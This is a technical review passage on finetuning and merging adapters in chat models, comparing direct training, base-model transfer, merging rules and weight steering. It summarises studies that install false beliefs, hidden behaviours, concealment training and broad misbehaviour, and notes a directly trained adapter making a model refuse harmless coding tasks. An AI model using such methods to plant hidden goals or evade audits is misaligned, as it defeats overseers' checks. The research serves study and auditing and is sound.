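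Someone who downloads a chat model can't change its pretraining, but can train it on documents before the behaviour training. Li and colleagues released two versions of Qwen3-32B, one with this extra stage and one without. The version without it had only the behaviour training described in the previous section. The other was first trained on machine-written documents about the philosophical outlook and then given the same kind of behaviour training.

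| Released version | GPQA | Murder rate | Data-theft rate | Mean harmful-act rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour training only | 46.0% | 4.7% | 20.0% | 12.3% |
| Documents, then behaviour training | 56.6% | 8.7% | 0.0% | 4.3% |

De la Fuente and Conmy measured both in one session. The version with the extra stage kept more general ability and showed the behaviour more strongly on average, though its murder rate was higher. So an extra stage doesn't necessarily add to the damage. Harmon and colleagues likewise found that most stages in published training pipelines cause only low to moderate forgetting.

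The evidence is thin. With one answer to each of the 198 questions, the unpaired standard error of the GPQA difference would be about five points, so the 10.6-point gap is about two standard errors. There is only one model of each kind, and the two-stage model also saw more data, so the order of training may not explain why it did better. Both models remain well below the original, whereas the one-run recipe with replay nearly matched it in a different session, so the document stage preserved less ability than replay did.

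### How well the behaviour survives further training

De la Fuente and Conmy then trained both released versions on generic prompts with answers in the student model's own style of reasoning. This wash-out test imitates a later user who finetunes the model for some ordinary purpose. They measured how much of the behaviour disappeared as

(harmful-act rate now − rate before the wash-out) / (original model's rate − rate before the wash-out)

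which is 0% if the behaviour is intact and 100% if the model is back where it started. At its worst point, the version with behaviour training only had lost 88% of the behaviour, and the one with the document stage 39%. To take invented rates, if behaviour training had lowered harmful acts from 42% to 10%, a loss of 88% would bring them back to about 38%, and a loss of 39% to about 22%. Each curve comes from a single run, so the large difference is more reliable than the exact figures.

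GPQA scores rose in both versions while the behaviour faded. The behaviour also faded when replay came after the behaviour training instead of during it. In terms of the earlier formula, the later stage moved the weights partly back towards the original model, which restored general ability but also removed the behaviour. A trainer who adds a stage to repair lost ability therefore has to measure the behaviour again afterwards.

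In further runs, behaviours installed with LoRA and with full finetuning survived a matched wash-out about equally well. The ordinary prompts in the first stage also affected survival, but most of these comparisons again used one seed, and they do not clearly rank the methods.

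## Training on the base model and adding the change to the chat model

Any further training of a chat model is a later stage, and it can erode the instruction training that came before. A trainer can keep the chat model out of this stage by training an adapter on the base model, which has no instruction training to lose, and attaching it to the chat model afterwards. If D is the change learned on the base model, the new model is

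W_chat + kD

where k is a scale chosen after training, with 1 as full strength. Training costs the same as it would on the chat model.

This is a form of the weight-space route. The result is W_base + D_chat + kD, where D_chat is the chat model's weights minus the base model's. D_chat and D are both changes from the base model, and the developer has already trained D_chat.

### Why transfer may do less harm

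A chat model is tuned for conversation, so when the new data are raw documents, part of its initial loss comes from their format. Training then pushes it away from answering questions and towards continuing documents. The base model already continues documents, so more of its training can go into learning the content. In *Shadow-FT*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained both versions of Qwen3-8B on the same data. The chat model began with a 22.6% higher loss than the base model and a gradient 3.25 times as large.

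Transfer assumes that D does nearly the same thing in both models. For small changes, its effects on any one output of the two models differ by about

k·D_chatᵀHD

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of that output with respect to the weights. The difference is small if instruction training barely changed the model, or if the two changes act on separate features.

To measure how close two models are, Wu and colleagues use

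σ = Σ|W_base − W_chat| / (Σ|W_base| + Σ|W_chat|)

which is 0 for identical weights. It was 0.016 for Llama-3.1-8B and below 0.05 for every pair they checked. Since the denominator counts both models, 0.016 means that the weights differ by about 3% of their average size. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because that 3% contains everything that turns the base model into a chat model. Sheikh's adapters, measured a little differently, also changed the weights by only 1% to 3%.

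### Chat Vector and Shadow-FT

*Chat Vector* (2023) proposed using the same sum to make chat models for other languages. The method subtracts the weights of the Llama 2 base model from those of its chat version, then adds the difference to a Llama 2 base model further pretrained in the new language.

Wu and colleagues applied the idea to finetuning in general. They trained 13 models on 2,000 varied instructions. For 11 of them, transfer gave a higher average score across tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge than training the chat model directly. Those tests overlap with the training data, so the scores combine gains from learning with losses from forgetting. In a second experiment, they trained models on coding and tested them on mathematics, or the reverse, which comes closer to measuring capability damage.

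| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Original chat model | Direct | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | coding | mathematics | 74.5 | 71.2 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | mathematics (LIMO) | coding | 72.7 | 70.7 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | mathematics (OpenR1) | coding | 72.7 | 67.1 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | coding | mathematics | 56.8 | 57.1 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | mathematics (LIMO) | coding | 50.9 | 49.9 | 51.8 |
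| Llama-3.1-8B | mathematics (OpenR1) | coding | 50.9 | 49.9 | 51.6 |

Direct training lowered the score in five of the six cases, while transfer never lowered it. Transfer's gains over the original model are less certain than the losses it avoided. In the first row, five extra correct answers on AIME, a competition with only 30 problems, account for 2.4 of the 2.9 points gained.

### GIFT: letting the chat model weight the training

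In Shadow-FT, the chat model plays no part until the end. Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, use it to decide how much each training token should count. Before training, the chat model reads every example once and assigns each answer token a probability

qₜ = P_chat(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

The adapter then trains on the base model to minimise

Σₜ qₜ · (−log P_base+D(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎))

A token that the chat model gives a probability of 0.9 counts 18 times as much as one it gives 0.05. Many unlikely tokens reflect only one writer's choice of words, and fitting them can change the model weights in ways that do not suit the chat model. In a set of mathematics solutions, low-confidence tokens made up 79.7% of the loss under plain transfer and 29.6% with the weighting.

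Ruan and colleagues trained on 2,000 of these solutions and tested the merged models on competition mathematics, the target task, and on MMLU and IFEval.

| Model | MMLU | IFEval | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B chat model | 68.7 | 71.2 | 41.3 |
| Direct training | not reported | not reported | 21.2 |
| Plain transfer | 68.6 | 71.9 | 38.0 |
| GIFT | 68.8 | 72.1 | 42.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B chat model | 63.2 | 73.8 | 16.8 |
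| Direct training | not reported | not reported | 8.9 |
| Plain transfer | 63.7 | 73.6 | 18.0 |
| GIFT | 63.7 | 74.7 | 22.0 |

Both forms of transfer changed MMLU and IFEval scores by less than a point, so GIFT's advantage is on the target task. There are no MMLU or IFEval scores for direct training, so these tests cannot establish whether transfer prevented any damage. Plain transfer also lowered Qwen's mathematics score by 3.3 points, a loss that the two tests did not detect. Direct training halved mathematics scores, but this may be partly due to a poorly suited learning rate, since every method used the same one.

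GIFT's weighting could make it harder to install an unusual behaviour. The chat model assigns low probability to the tokens that express such a behaviour, so the adapter would learn least from them. Ruan and colleagues tested GIFT on mathematics, medical questions and summarising, where this problem hardly arises.

### The drilling-report study

Guerra, Paes and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on raw documents in *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering*. They had about 17,000 Portuguese reports on oil well drilling, full of abbreviations and technical terms, and wanted a chat model that could answer questions about such reports.

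They trained rank-32 adapters for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the text of the reports. For each model, they trained one adapter on the chat version and another on the base version. Training ran for 1,500 steps, slightly more than one pass through the reports, and they saved a checkpoint every 300 steps. They then attached every checkpoint to the chat model at ten scales, from 0.1 to 1.0, and had it answer questions about an extract from a drilling report.

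They scored the answers with BERTScore, which uses another language model to compare the meanings of the words in each answer and a reference answer. Precision falls when an answer adds material that isn't in the reference, recall falls when it omits material that is, and F1 combines the two.

Transfer beat direct training at every checkpoint on both models, both at full scale and on average over the smaller scales. With the directly trained adapters at full scale, both models scored below their original chat versions at every checkpoint. On average over the smaller scales, Qwen scored above its original version and Llama scored just below its own.

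The transferred adapters also did better at reduced scale. The table shows F1 for the checkpoint that Guerra and colleagues selected for each model.

| Transferred adapter | Qwen2.5-7B, step 1,200 | Llama-3.1-8B, step 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over scales below 1 | 71.2 | 67.0 |
| Best scale | 71.9 at k = 0.3 | 68.5 at k = 0.4 |
| Full scale | 68.8 | 63.2 |

At full scale, Qwen scored about the same as the untouched chat model and Llama scored lower, so whether the adapter helped depended on the scale. The decline came from lower precision, while recall stayed above the untouched chat model's at every scale. This would fit models that still found the relevant facts but added unwanted text around them.

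Guerra and colleagues tested only the target task, not mathematics, general knowledge or any other unrelated ability, and they say the effect on general capabilities remains unexplored. Their results therefore support transfer as a way to learn from documents, but do not show whether it damages other abilities. The best F1 scores are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same test questions to choose the checkpoint and the scale. The ranking of the two approaches is more reliable because it held at every checkpoint.

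### General ability after installing beliefs and behaviours

In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) measured general ability as the average of tests of knowledge, science, instruction following and tool use. They installed five false beliefs in Qwen3-14B by training on machine-written documents that present the beliefs as true. To keep the comparison fair, they matched the transferred model with the earliest directly trained checkpoint that held the beliefs as strongly. They scored preference coherence from 0 to 100.

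| Qwen3-14B | False belief | General ability | Preference coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 9.8 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Direct, end of training | 92.8 | 63.6 | 30.6 |
| Direct, matched checkpoint | 84.2 | 66.3 | 33.1 |
| Transferred, k = 1 | 81.8 | 78.1 | 60.1 |

At nearly equal strength, direct training lowered general ability by 12.6 points, while transfer lowered it by 0.8. This is the clearest evidence for transfer, though it comes from one model.

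Transfer's advantage was smaller for four of the hidden behaviours from AuditBench. Qwen3-14B lost about three points with transfer and six with direct training. Llama-3.3-70B lost six either way, but transfer instilled the behaviour much less strongly. Its score for behaviour strength rose from 27.2 before training to 42.5 with transfer and 74.6 with direct training. A second stage that taught the models to hide the behaviour removed Qwen's advantage, leaving it 10.8 points down with transfer and 9.1 without.

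Nutter and colleagues then tested whether the adapter has to be trained on the base model or whether any earlier checkpoint would do. They trained adapters at several points in the development of OLMo-3-32B, whose intermediate checkpoints are public, and attached each to the later versions. Only the adapter trained before instruction training preserved preference coherence. Adapters from partly instruction-trained checkpoints did about as much harm as direct training, so moving an adapter between checkpoints does not by itself prevent the harm.

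### A test that found little difference

In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small adapters to make chat models behave more ethically and resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The training data were about 18,000 stories and advice conversations based on the principles Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They also trained a control adapter on similar documents about careful work, with no ethical content. They then subtracted the control from the first adapter to try to remove changes in style and format and leave the principles.

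The researchers normally trained adapters on the base model and added them to the chat model. To check this choice, they also trained adapters directly on the chat versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, and called the difference in results "marginal and inconsistent". The two approaches worked about equally well against single-prompt attacks, and neither was consistently better on alignment tests. Direct training worked better against attacks spread over a long conversation, especially for Qwen.

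Transferring an adapter from the base model often reduced general ability less than training one directly on the chat model. On a coding benchmark, Qwen with a directly trained adapter often refused harmless tasks that it would attempt with a transferred one. At least part of the gap therefore comes from refusals rather than lost programming skill.

Transfer still reduced general ability. Averaged over three training seeds, the transferred adapters with the control subtracted lowered Qwen3.5-4B's MMLU score by 4 points, its coding score by 21 points (from 45.8%), and its tool-use score by 14 points (from 78.3%).

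### What could explain the disagreement

The studies disagree more about the target task than about general ability. Guerra and colleagues found that transfer had a consistent advantage in answering questions about drilling. Lowet and Kurzeja had mixed results, mainly on safety, but they also found that transfer often preserved more general ability.

Adapter size may explain some of the remaining difference. Lowet and Kurzeja trained only 213,000 parameters in Qwen3.5-4B, using rank-4 adapters on eight matrices. Rank-32 adapters on all the large matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, as in the drilling study, have more than 80 million. A very small adapter may disturb a chat model too little for transfer to offer much protection. Subtracting the control could also leave less for transfer to protect against, because it removes format changes that direct training would otherwise leave behind.

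The data also differed. Stories and advice in ordinary prose are closer to a chat model's usual output than abbreviated drilling records are. This cannot be the whole explanation, because direct training on machine-written documents did great damage in the false-belief experiment.

A badly chosen learning rate could also exaggerate the benefit of transfer. Guerra and colleagues used the same rate for both approaches, and direct training improved when they scaled its adapter down, which suggests that the update was too large. But Nutter and colleagues tried lower rates in a full finetuning experiment where direct training had cut accuracy on primary-school mathematics from 82% to 3%, while transfer had cut it to 65%. Lower rates reduced the collapse only by weakening the trained behaviour. None of these experiments isolates the cause of transfer's advantage, so a trainer with access to both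 the base and chat models should try both approaches.

### Practical conditions

Transfer is possible only if the developer has published the base model. Wu and colleagues name Qwen3-32B as a model without a published base, so the experiments on the philosophical outlook described earlier could not use transfer.

The base model must also be the one the developer used to make the chat model. An adapter can load into another model with matching matrix shapes, but its changes may not have the intended effect there. If the developer releases a new chat version built on the same base, the trainer can reuse the adapter. In the OLMo experiment, one adapter trained on the base model preserved coherence in every later version, including those trained with reinforcement learning. When the training examples are conversations, the base model must be trained on them in the chat model's format, with the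 same markers for each speaker's turn.

The best scale varies too much to use 1 by default. It was 0.3 to 0.4 for the drilling reports, while in Shadow-FT the mathematics score of Llama-3.1-8B stayed within a point at scales from 0.7 to 1.5. Nutter and colleagues needed a much larger scale for conversations containing bad medical advice. Direct training made Qwen3-14B give misaligned answers to 15.0% of unrelated questions, while the transferred adapter did so for 0.13% at a scale of 1 and 15.8% at a scale of 3. A trainer should try values from about 0.25 to 3 on held-out prompts, measuring both general ability and how strongly the model shows the trained behaviour.

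## Adding several adapters together

A developer with one adapter for a house style and another for medical advice may want both in the same model. In the weight-space approach, the developer adds the adapters' updates D₁ and D₂, scaled by a and b, to the starting weights W, giving W + aD₁ + bD₂. Each adapter was trained only on its own data, so the two updates can disturb each other when combined, which researchers call interference.

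### Updates that agree, oppose or lie at right angles

The usual measure of an update's size is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a sum of two updates,

‖D₁ + D₂‖² = ‖D₁‖² + ‖D₂‖² + 2⟨D₁, D₂⟩

where ⟨D₁, D₂⟩ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose D₁ is the two-by-two matrix [3 0; 0 0], with a semicolon between the rows. Its size is 3. The table adds three different updates to it, each of size 4.

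| D₂ | Relation to D₁ | D₁ + D₂ | Size of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4 0; 0 0] | agrees | [7 0; 0 0] | 7 |
| [−4 0; 0 0] | opposes | [−1 0; 0 0] | 1 |
| [0 0; 0 4] | at right angles | [3 0; 0 4] | 5 |

When the adapters' updates point in the same direction, their sum goes further that way than either training run did. Tang and colleagues call this over-amplification and say it often harms instruction following. When the updates point in opposite directions, they mostly cancel, and here the small remainder reverses the first adapter's effect. When they are at right angles, the sum keeps both in full.

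Two adapters can still interfere when their weights are at right angles. The update [0 4; 0 0] is also at right angles to D₁, but it changes the same output. If an input has a 1 in both positions, D₁ adds 3 to that output and the other update adds 4, so the total is again 7. How much two adapters interfere therefore depends on the inputs as well as the weights.

Even adapters that leave each other alone add to the total change in the model. Xu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *A Margin Perspective on LoRA*, worked out the effect for a simple linear classifier whose tasks have inputs at right angles to one another. They measured its margin on the original task, which is how far the right answer's score exceeds the best wrong one, relative to the size of all the weights. Merging multiplies this margin by

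ρ / √(ρ² + Σ aᵢ²‖Dᵢ‖²)

where ρ is the size of the original weights and aᵢ is the coefficient of adapter i. Four adapters that are each a fifth as large as the original weights shrink the margin by about 7% at full scale and 2% at half scale. In this idealised case the classifier still gives exactly the same answers on its old task, because the adapters do not respond to those inputs. The formula is a reason to keep the total update small, but it does not predict how much ability a language model will lose.

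### Adding products and adding factors

Adding the factors of two LoRA adapters instead of their products introduces the cross terms described in the first section. The right-angled pair from the table shows their effect. Let B₁ be the column (1, 0) and A₁ the row (3, 0), and let B₂ be the column (0, 1) and A₂ the row (0, 4). Then

B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ = [3 0; 0 4]

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = [3 4; 3 4]

The additional 4 and 3 are the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁. Each connects the input one adapter responds to with the output the other changes. They also increase the size of the update from 5 to about 7.1.

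Averaging the factors also weakens each adapter's own effect more than intended, because halving both B₁ and A₁ reduces their product to a quarter rather than a half. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decouple and Orthogonalize*, blamed cross terms for the poor results of merging factors, but *Mostly Reading* (2026) points out that part of that loss came from this unintended shrinking. When the adapters' own weights were matched, the cross terms still lowered scores by about ten points on eight image tasks, but they made little difference for adapters trained on documents.

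*Open Vision Banana* (2026) stores the weighted sum of several adapters' updates exactly, as a single adapter. It stacks the A matrices vertically and places the B matrices side by side, with each B multiplied by its adapter's coefficient. Two rank-16 adapters become one rank-32 adapter with no cross terms. Keeping this adapter separate from the base weights also avoids the rounding that can occur when a trainer merges a small update into them.

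### Four merging rules

Suppose two adapters change four weights by D₁ = (6, −4, 1, 0) and D₂ = (2, 5, 0, −1). Four common rules combine them differently.

- **Plain summing** adds the updates at full strength, which gives (8, 1, 1, −1).
- **Scaled summing**, or task arithmetic, multiplies that sum by a coefficient λ. At λ = 0.5 the result is (4, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5). Ilharco and colleagues introduced this method for task vectors.
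- **TIES** first keeps only the largest entries of each update. Keeping half leaves (6, −4, 0, 0) and (2, 5, 0, 0). It then picks a sign for each weight by adding the remaining entries. For the second weight, −4 + 5 is positive. Finally, it averages the entries that have the chosen sign and ignores the rest, giving (4, 5, 0, 0), which the user can scale.
- **DARE** deletes a random share of each update's entries and enlarges the others to compensate, then adds the updates. If it deletes half, it doubles the rest, so D₁ might become (12, 0, 2, 0).

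DARE leaves each update unchanged on average over its random choices, so at a coefficient of 1 it is a plain sum with added noise. TIES takes an average, so its result is often smaller than the plain sum. Differences between the rules at their default settings may therefore partly reflect differences in update size.

Adapters of very different sizes are hard to merge by any of these rules, because the largest one dominates. Zheng and colleagues found that LoRA adapters for different tasks varied more in size than updates from full finetuning did, and that merges did worse as the variation grew. Their method combines column lengths and directions separately. On eight language tasks, a small T5 model averaged 75.7% before training and 84.6% with a separate finetuned version for each task. Merging by scaled summing reached 77.4%, and their method reached 80.9%.

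The choice of rule does not always matter much. Xu and colleagues compared five standard rules with their own on six sets of classification tasks. With every rule, the merged models kept 92.9% to 93.3% of the separate models' accuracy.

### Checking downloaded adapters before merging

Public websites offer thousands of ready-made adapters, so a trainer can try the weight-space route without any training. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, found that some of these adapters are unusable and can badly distort a measurement of damage. They propose two checks:

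1. The base model named in the adapter's configuration file must exactly match the model that will receive it.
2. The Frobenius norm of the whole update, taken over all layers, must be greater than 1.

Two of six adapters listed for the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B failed the checks. One, described as a coding adapter, had a norm of 0.02 and changed almost nothing. The other had a norm of about 46, and its configuration file showed that its developer had trained it on Llama 3, not Llama 3.1.

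Plain summing of four adapters, including the two faulty ones, lowered the score on GSM8K, the primary-school mathematics test, by 21.7 points. Replacing the faulty adapters with two sound ones reduced the loss to 9.2 points. Skipping the checks therefore made the damage look about 12 points worse in this comparison, which Aharon and colleagues round to "∼10pp" in their summary.

Nearly all of the inflation came from the Llama 3 adapter. Adding it to the four sound adapters cut GSM8K from 61.5% to 38.1%, while adding the near-empty one lowered it by 0.3 points. The Llama 3 adapter had the wrong base model and was almost three times the size of any adapter that passed, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences. A quick behavioural test would have missed the problem, because the adapter's effect on ten short prompts looked normal.

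Aharon and colleagues also randomly sampled 80 adapters from search results for the Llama model and a Mistral model. Only six passed both checks. Of the other 74, most of those that loaded were made for a different base model and may work well on it. A search for "mistral 7b" returns adapters for several versions, and an adapter for the wrong version usually loads without an error, so the mismatch can go unnoticed.

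#### What merging four sound adapters cost

The four adapters that passed were for mathematics, coding, general language tasks and medicine. Aharon and colleagues merged them using several rules, each with a default setting, and tested the results on the full benchmarks.

| Llama-3.1-8B chat model | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapters | 70.7 | 62.8 | 15.4 |
| Plain summing | 60.3 | 44.5 | 14.2 |
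| Scaled summing, λ = 0.5 | 70.5 | 56.1 | 17.0 |
| TIES | 71.2 | 54.3 | 17.2 |
| DARE | 62.2 | 45.7 | 14.4 |

Plain summing lowered scores by 10.5 points on GSM8K and 18.3 on HumanEval, the coding test. DARE did about as badly, as one would expect of a noisy plain sum. At a scale of 0.5, GSM8K was back near its original level, but HumanEval was still 6.7 points down. The standard errors are about 1.3 points on GSM8K and 3.9 on HumanEval. Lowering the scale to 0.3 brings the model closer to the original, yet GSM8K fell to 67.5%, so the near-perfect recovery at 0.5 is probably partly luck.

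Most of the GSM8K loss seems to come from the adapters themselves rather than from interference between them. Applied alone, the mathematics adapter changed the score by −4.7 points, the general one by −5.3, the coding one by −2.2 and the medical one by +1.6. These changes add up to −10.6, almost exactly the loss from the plain sum, though a match this close must be partly chance. An adapter's size was a poor guide to its harm, since the general adapter, with a norm of 1.1, did as much damage as the mathematics adapter, with a norm of 16.6.

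The study does not measure behaviour strength, which limits what the good result at half scale means. The model had learned very little from these adapters. The mathematics adapter raised MATH-500 by one point, and the coding adapter lowered HumanEval by three. Without any of the four adapters, the model would have scored 70.7% on MATH-500 and 62.8% on HumanEval, as well as or better than nearly every merge in the table. Someone who needs an adapter's behaviour would need to check how much of it remains at half scale.

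Aharon and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Two of the four candidate adapters failed because their developers had trained them on versions 0.1 and 0.2, a mismatch the size check would not have caught. Merging the other two, for mathematics and general tasks, lowered the GSM8K score from 49.8% to 44.7% with plain summing, 49.2% with summing at a scale of 0.5, 46.5% with TIES and 41.9% with DARE. Scaled summing again did little harm. Separately, the two adapters changed the score by +2.9 and −13.3 points, a total loss of 10.4, but plain summing lost only 5.1, so the near-additive pattern on Llama is not a general rule. The replication covers only GSM8K because a problem with the prompt format gave even the original Mistral model a score of 4.3% on HumanEval.

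Checking the adapters for faults helped more than using a more elaborate rule to combine them. Replacing the faulty Llama adapters improved GSM8K by about 12 points, while making each new adapter orthogonal to the earlier ones improved it by 2 points over plain summing on the sound adapters. In a search over separate coefficients, the best setting for GSM8K subtracted half of the mathematics adapter. It scored 67.2% on the full test, which was better than plain summing but worse than using a coefficient of 0.5 for every adapter.

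### Contrastive weight steering

Subtraction can also make an adapter more specific. Training a model to flatter its users changes its style, its answer length and anything else the examples have in common as well. Contrastive weight steering, the method in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, tries to remove these other changes by subtracting a second adapter.

The researchers instruct a model to show a trait, such as flattery, and collect its answers to simple questions. They then collect answers under an instruction to show the opposite trait. They remove the instructions and train one adapter on each set of answers, both from the same starting model. If the updates are D₊ and D₋, the new model is

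W + k(D₊ − D₋)

with k chosen afterwards. Suppose that D₊ = (3, 2) and D₋ = (−3, 2), where the first number controls the trait and the second the style of the answers. The difference is (6, 0), so the change in style has cancelled out. At k = ½ the model gets the trait at its original strength and nothing else. A negative k pushes it towards the opposite trait.

How well the shared changes cancel depends on how closely the two runs match. If the flattering answers are much longer than the blunt ones, part of the difference will reflect length. Random changes that the runs do not share will not cancel either. Lowet and Kurzeja used the same idea when they subtracted a control adapter (see the previous section), except that their control was neutral instead of opposite. Their models still lost general ability after the subtraction.

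#### Comparison with activation steering

Activation steering leaves the weights alone and adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity each time it runs. The researchers compared the two methods on several traits:

- **Flattery.** On questions unlike those used to build the vectors, activation steering was surprisingly weak, especially at changing the content of an answer and not just its tone. Weight steering worked better.
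- **Willingness to do wrong.** The effect of weight steering carried over to multiple-choice questions about ethical and unethical actions, while that of activation steering carried over less well. When the model reasoned first, activation steering also produced more final answers that contradicted the reasoning.
- **Refusal.** The researchers trained a model never to refuse mathematics questions, then tried to restore its refusals using only a narrow set of extremely harmful requests. The test consisted of harmful requests phrased like school mathematics problems. Weight steering restored refusals and activation steering on the same data did not. Simply mixing refusal examples into the original training also generalised surprisingly far.

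The researchers conclude that weight steering often gives stronger control over behaviour than activation steering before general ability declines. Comparing the methods along a trade-off curve is the right approach, but their measure of general ability is weak. They tested side effects only with narrow multiple-choice questions, which can miss damage to long reasoning, and they acknowledge that a fuller picture would need broader capability tests. They also tested only one form of activation steering, on fairly simple tasks. They did little to optimise weight steering, so it might do better with more tuning. The evidence makes contrastive steering worth trying, but anyone using it should run a hard test with long answers at each value of k.

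### Longer training of the parts makes merges worse

Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) found in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* that training each adapter until it is as good as possible is usually a mistake if the adapters will be merged. They trained separate models for eight image tasks or seven language tasks, stopped them after 2 to 2,048 steps, and merged those trained for the same number of steps. They chose new merging coefficients for every merge.

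With full finetuning of a small T5 language model, the separate models' average accuracy rose from 78.2% at 256 steps to about 82% at 2,048, while that of their scaled sum fell from 73.7% to 70.1%. LoRA made the decline worse on the image tasks. The LoRA merges were most accurate at about 128 steps. By 2,048 steps, accuracy had fallen from 67.0% to 61.1% with scaled summing and from 66.9% to 50.7% with TIES, although the separate models had improved by about a point. Plain averaging of fully finetuned models mostly avoided the decline, but its best results were worse than those of the other merging rules.

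Horoi and colleagues attribute the decline to memorisation. Late in training, most of the remaining loss comes from a small share of difficult or unusual examples. They measured memorisation as the gap between a model's confidence in the right answer when it had trained on an example and when it had not. For the hardest image examples, the gap grew from 0.21 at 256 steps to 0.45 at 2,048, while for the easiest it never exceeded 0.01. Merging mostly undid this late learning. More than half of the examples that a separate model got right but the merged model got wrong were among the hardest 30%.

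The updates also grew over this period, but their growth alone cannot explain the decline, because a smaller coefficient would have compensated for it. The remedy is to stop training earlier rather than leave out the hardest examples, which made merges worse. When Horoi and colleagues stopped training each image adapter once its accuracy on held-out examples levelled off, scaled summing reached 68.0%, and the separate adapters were no worse than those trained for 2,048 steps. The decline was also smaller for adapters of higher rank.

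The largest model in this study had three billion weights. The study reports scores only for the merged tasks, so they measure how much the merged model loses of what each part learned, not how much general ability it loses. Someone installing a behaviour can benefit from saving checkpoints during training and trying to merge the earlier ones, since the last checkpoint of each run may look best alone but still merge badly.

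### Behaviours that no one trained for

Finetuning can produce behaviours that were never in the training data, and merging affects these differently. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied adapters trained to give bad medical or financial advice, which also make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. They mixed each adapter with another according to

(1 − λ)D₁ + λD₂

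after scaling D₂ to the size of D₁.

The medical and financial adapters on Qwen2.5-14B each caused broad misbehaviour, and an equal mix of the two misbehaved on unrelated questions 95% as often as expected from the two parents. When the partner was a harmless adapter, an equal mix kept only 1% of the broad misbehaviour. A coefficient of one half can therefore remove almost all of a behaviour, so the good benchmark scores at half scale in the audit study are weak evidence that the adapters are useful.

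The broad misbehaviour also faded faster than the bad advice the adapters had learned directly. With 40% of a harmless adapter in the mix, the medical adapter on Qwen kept 37% of its bad medical advice but only 10% of its wider misbehaviour. Across four adapters and seven mixing levels, the directly learned advice survived significantly better than the broad misbehaviour in 22 of 28 comparisons and significantly worse in none. A developer who tests a merged model only on general questions could conclude that it is safe when it still gives dangerous medical advice. These figures depend on a language model's judgments of the answers, though it agreed with a human on 90% of a sample of 62.

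Of the main rules in Zhou and Rodolà's study, TIES weakened the adapters' effects most, and linear mixing and DARE weakened them least. With 10% of the harmless adapter, linear mixing on Qwen kept 85% of the broad misbehaviour and TIES kept 48%. Aharon and colleagues found that TIES was among the best rules for preserving the original model's abilities. These findings could both hold, because a rule that weakens the adapters should preserve more of the original model's abilities and less of the adapters' effects.

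Zhou and Rodolà also found an ability that merging did not produce. They used activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. One adapter was trained to classify that activity, another to answer questions about hidden instructions, and a third on both tasks together. The researchers then tested them on a task none had practised, discovering a secret word that another model was concealing. The jointly trained oracle succeeded in 23.7% of attempts on Qwen3-8B. Neither single-task oracle exceeded 9.5%, and the merges the researchers tried scored between 6.2% and 12.6%, although the best of them kept 84% of the joint oracle's skill at classification.

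To see why, they found the weighted sum of the two single-task updates that was closest to the joint update, but it accounted for only 37% of the joint update's squared size. The remainder scored 0% on its own, but adding it back in increasing amounts raised the success rate from 9.7% to 23.7%. The 37% is weaker evidence than the test scores, because separate training runs often reach different weights even when they learn the same thing. Together, these results indicate that training on both datasets at once taught the model something that no choice of the coefficients a and b could recover from the separate adapters.

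## The three routes tested on the same task

Most of the experiments described so far test only one route, so differences in models, data and tests could explain why one route seems to do less damage than another. Morrison and colleagues published an early direct comparison in October 2024, and later studies have compared at least two of the routes.

### Adding one skill to a Llama 2 model

Morrison and colleagues first trained the seven-billion-weight Llama 2 on about 275,000 instructions to make a general chat model. They had removed the science, coding and refusal examples from this set, leaving the model room to improve in those areas. They then added each skill by continuing to train the chat model (staged), by retraining the pretrained model on the old and new data together (one run), or by adding a separately trained update to the chat model (weight-space).

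The comparison covered five amounts of new data for the staged and one-run routes, and five coefficients from 0.2 to 1 for the weight-space route. The general score averages five tests: MMLU, GSM8K, Big-Bench Hard (a set of hard reasoning problems), TruthfulQA (which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions) and AlpacaEval (which uses a language model to grade answers to open-ended requests). The science score averages nine tasks on scientific papers, such as extracting facts from them.

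The table shows the model from each route that scored highest on a separate set of science questions.

| Route | General | Relative change | Science | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 49.9 | | 27.9 | |
| Staged | 33.7 | −32.5% | 40.6 | 1,005 |
| One run | 50.6 | +1.4% | 37.8 | 11,766 |
| Weight-space | 47.1 | −5.6% | 38.2 | 479 |

The one-run model's general score was 3.5 points higher than the weight-space model's, and the comparison is fair because the two learned almost the same amount of science. The staged model learned slightly more science than either but lost almost a third of its general score.

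The step counts cover the whole search and assume one pass through the data. A single staged run on all the science examples takes 479 steps, the same as the weight-space route. Staged training took more steps in total only because the researchers tried five amounts of data. A single one-run model takes about 2,630 steps because it repeats the training on the general instructions.

The staged model's AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 17.0, which accounts for about 70% of the drop in its average score. GSM8K fell by 10.5 points and MMLU by 3.6, while Big-Bench Hard hardly changed. The science examples may have taught the model to answer ordinary requests in the wrong style, as short factual answers did in the replay experiments.

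The staged route also had no replay, whereas the one-run route trained on all 275,000 general instructions, so the gap between them reflects replay as well as the number of stages. In a further test, Morrison and colleagues mixed an equal amount of general data into the science stage, then added the resulting weight change back at various strengths. The mixed version lost much less general ability and learned more science.

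#### Why another table gives different numbers

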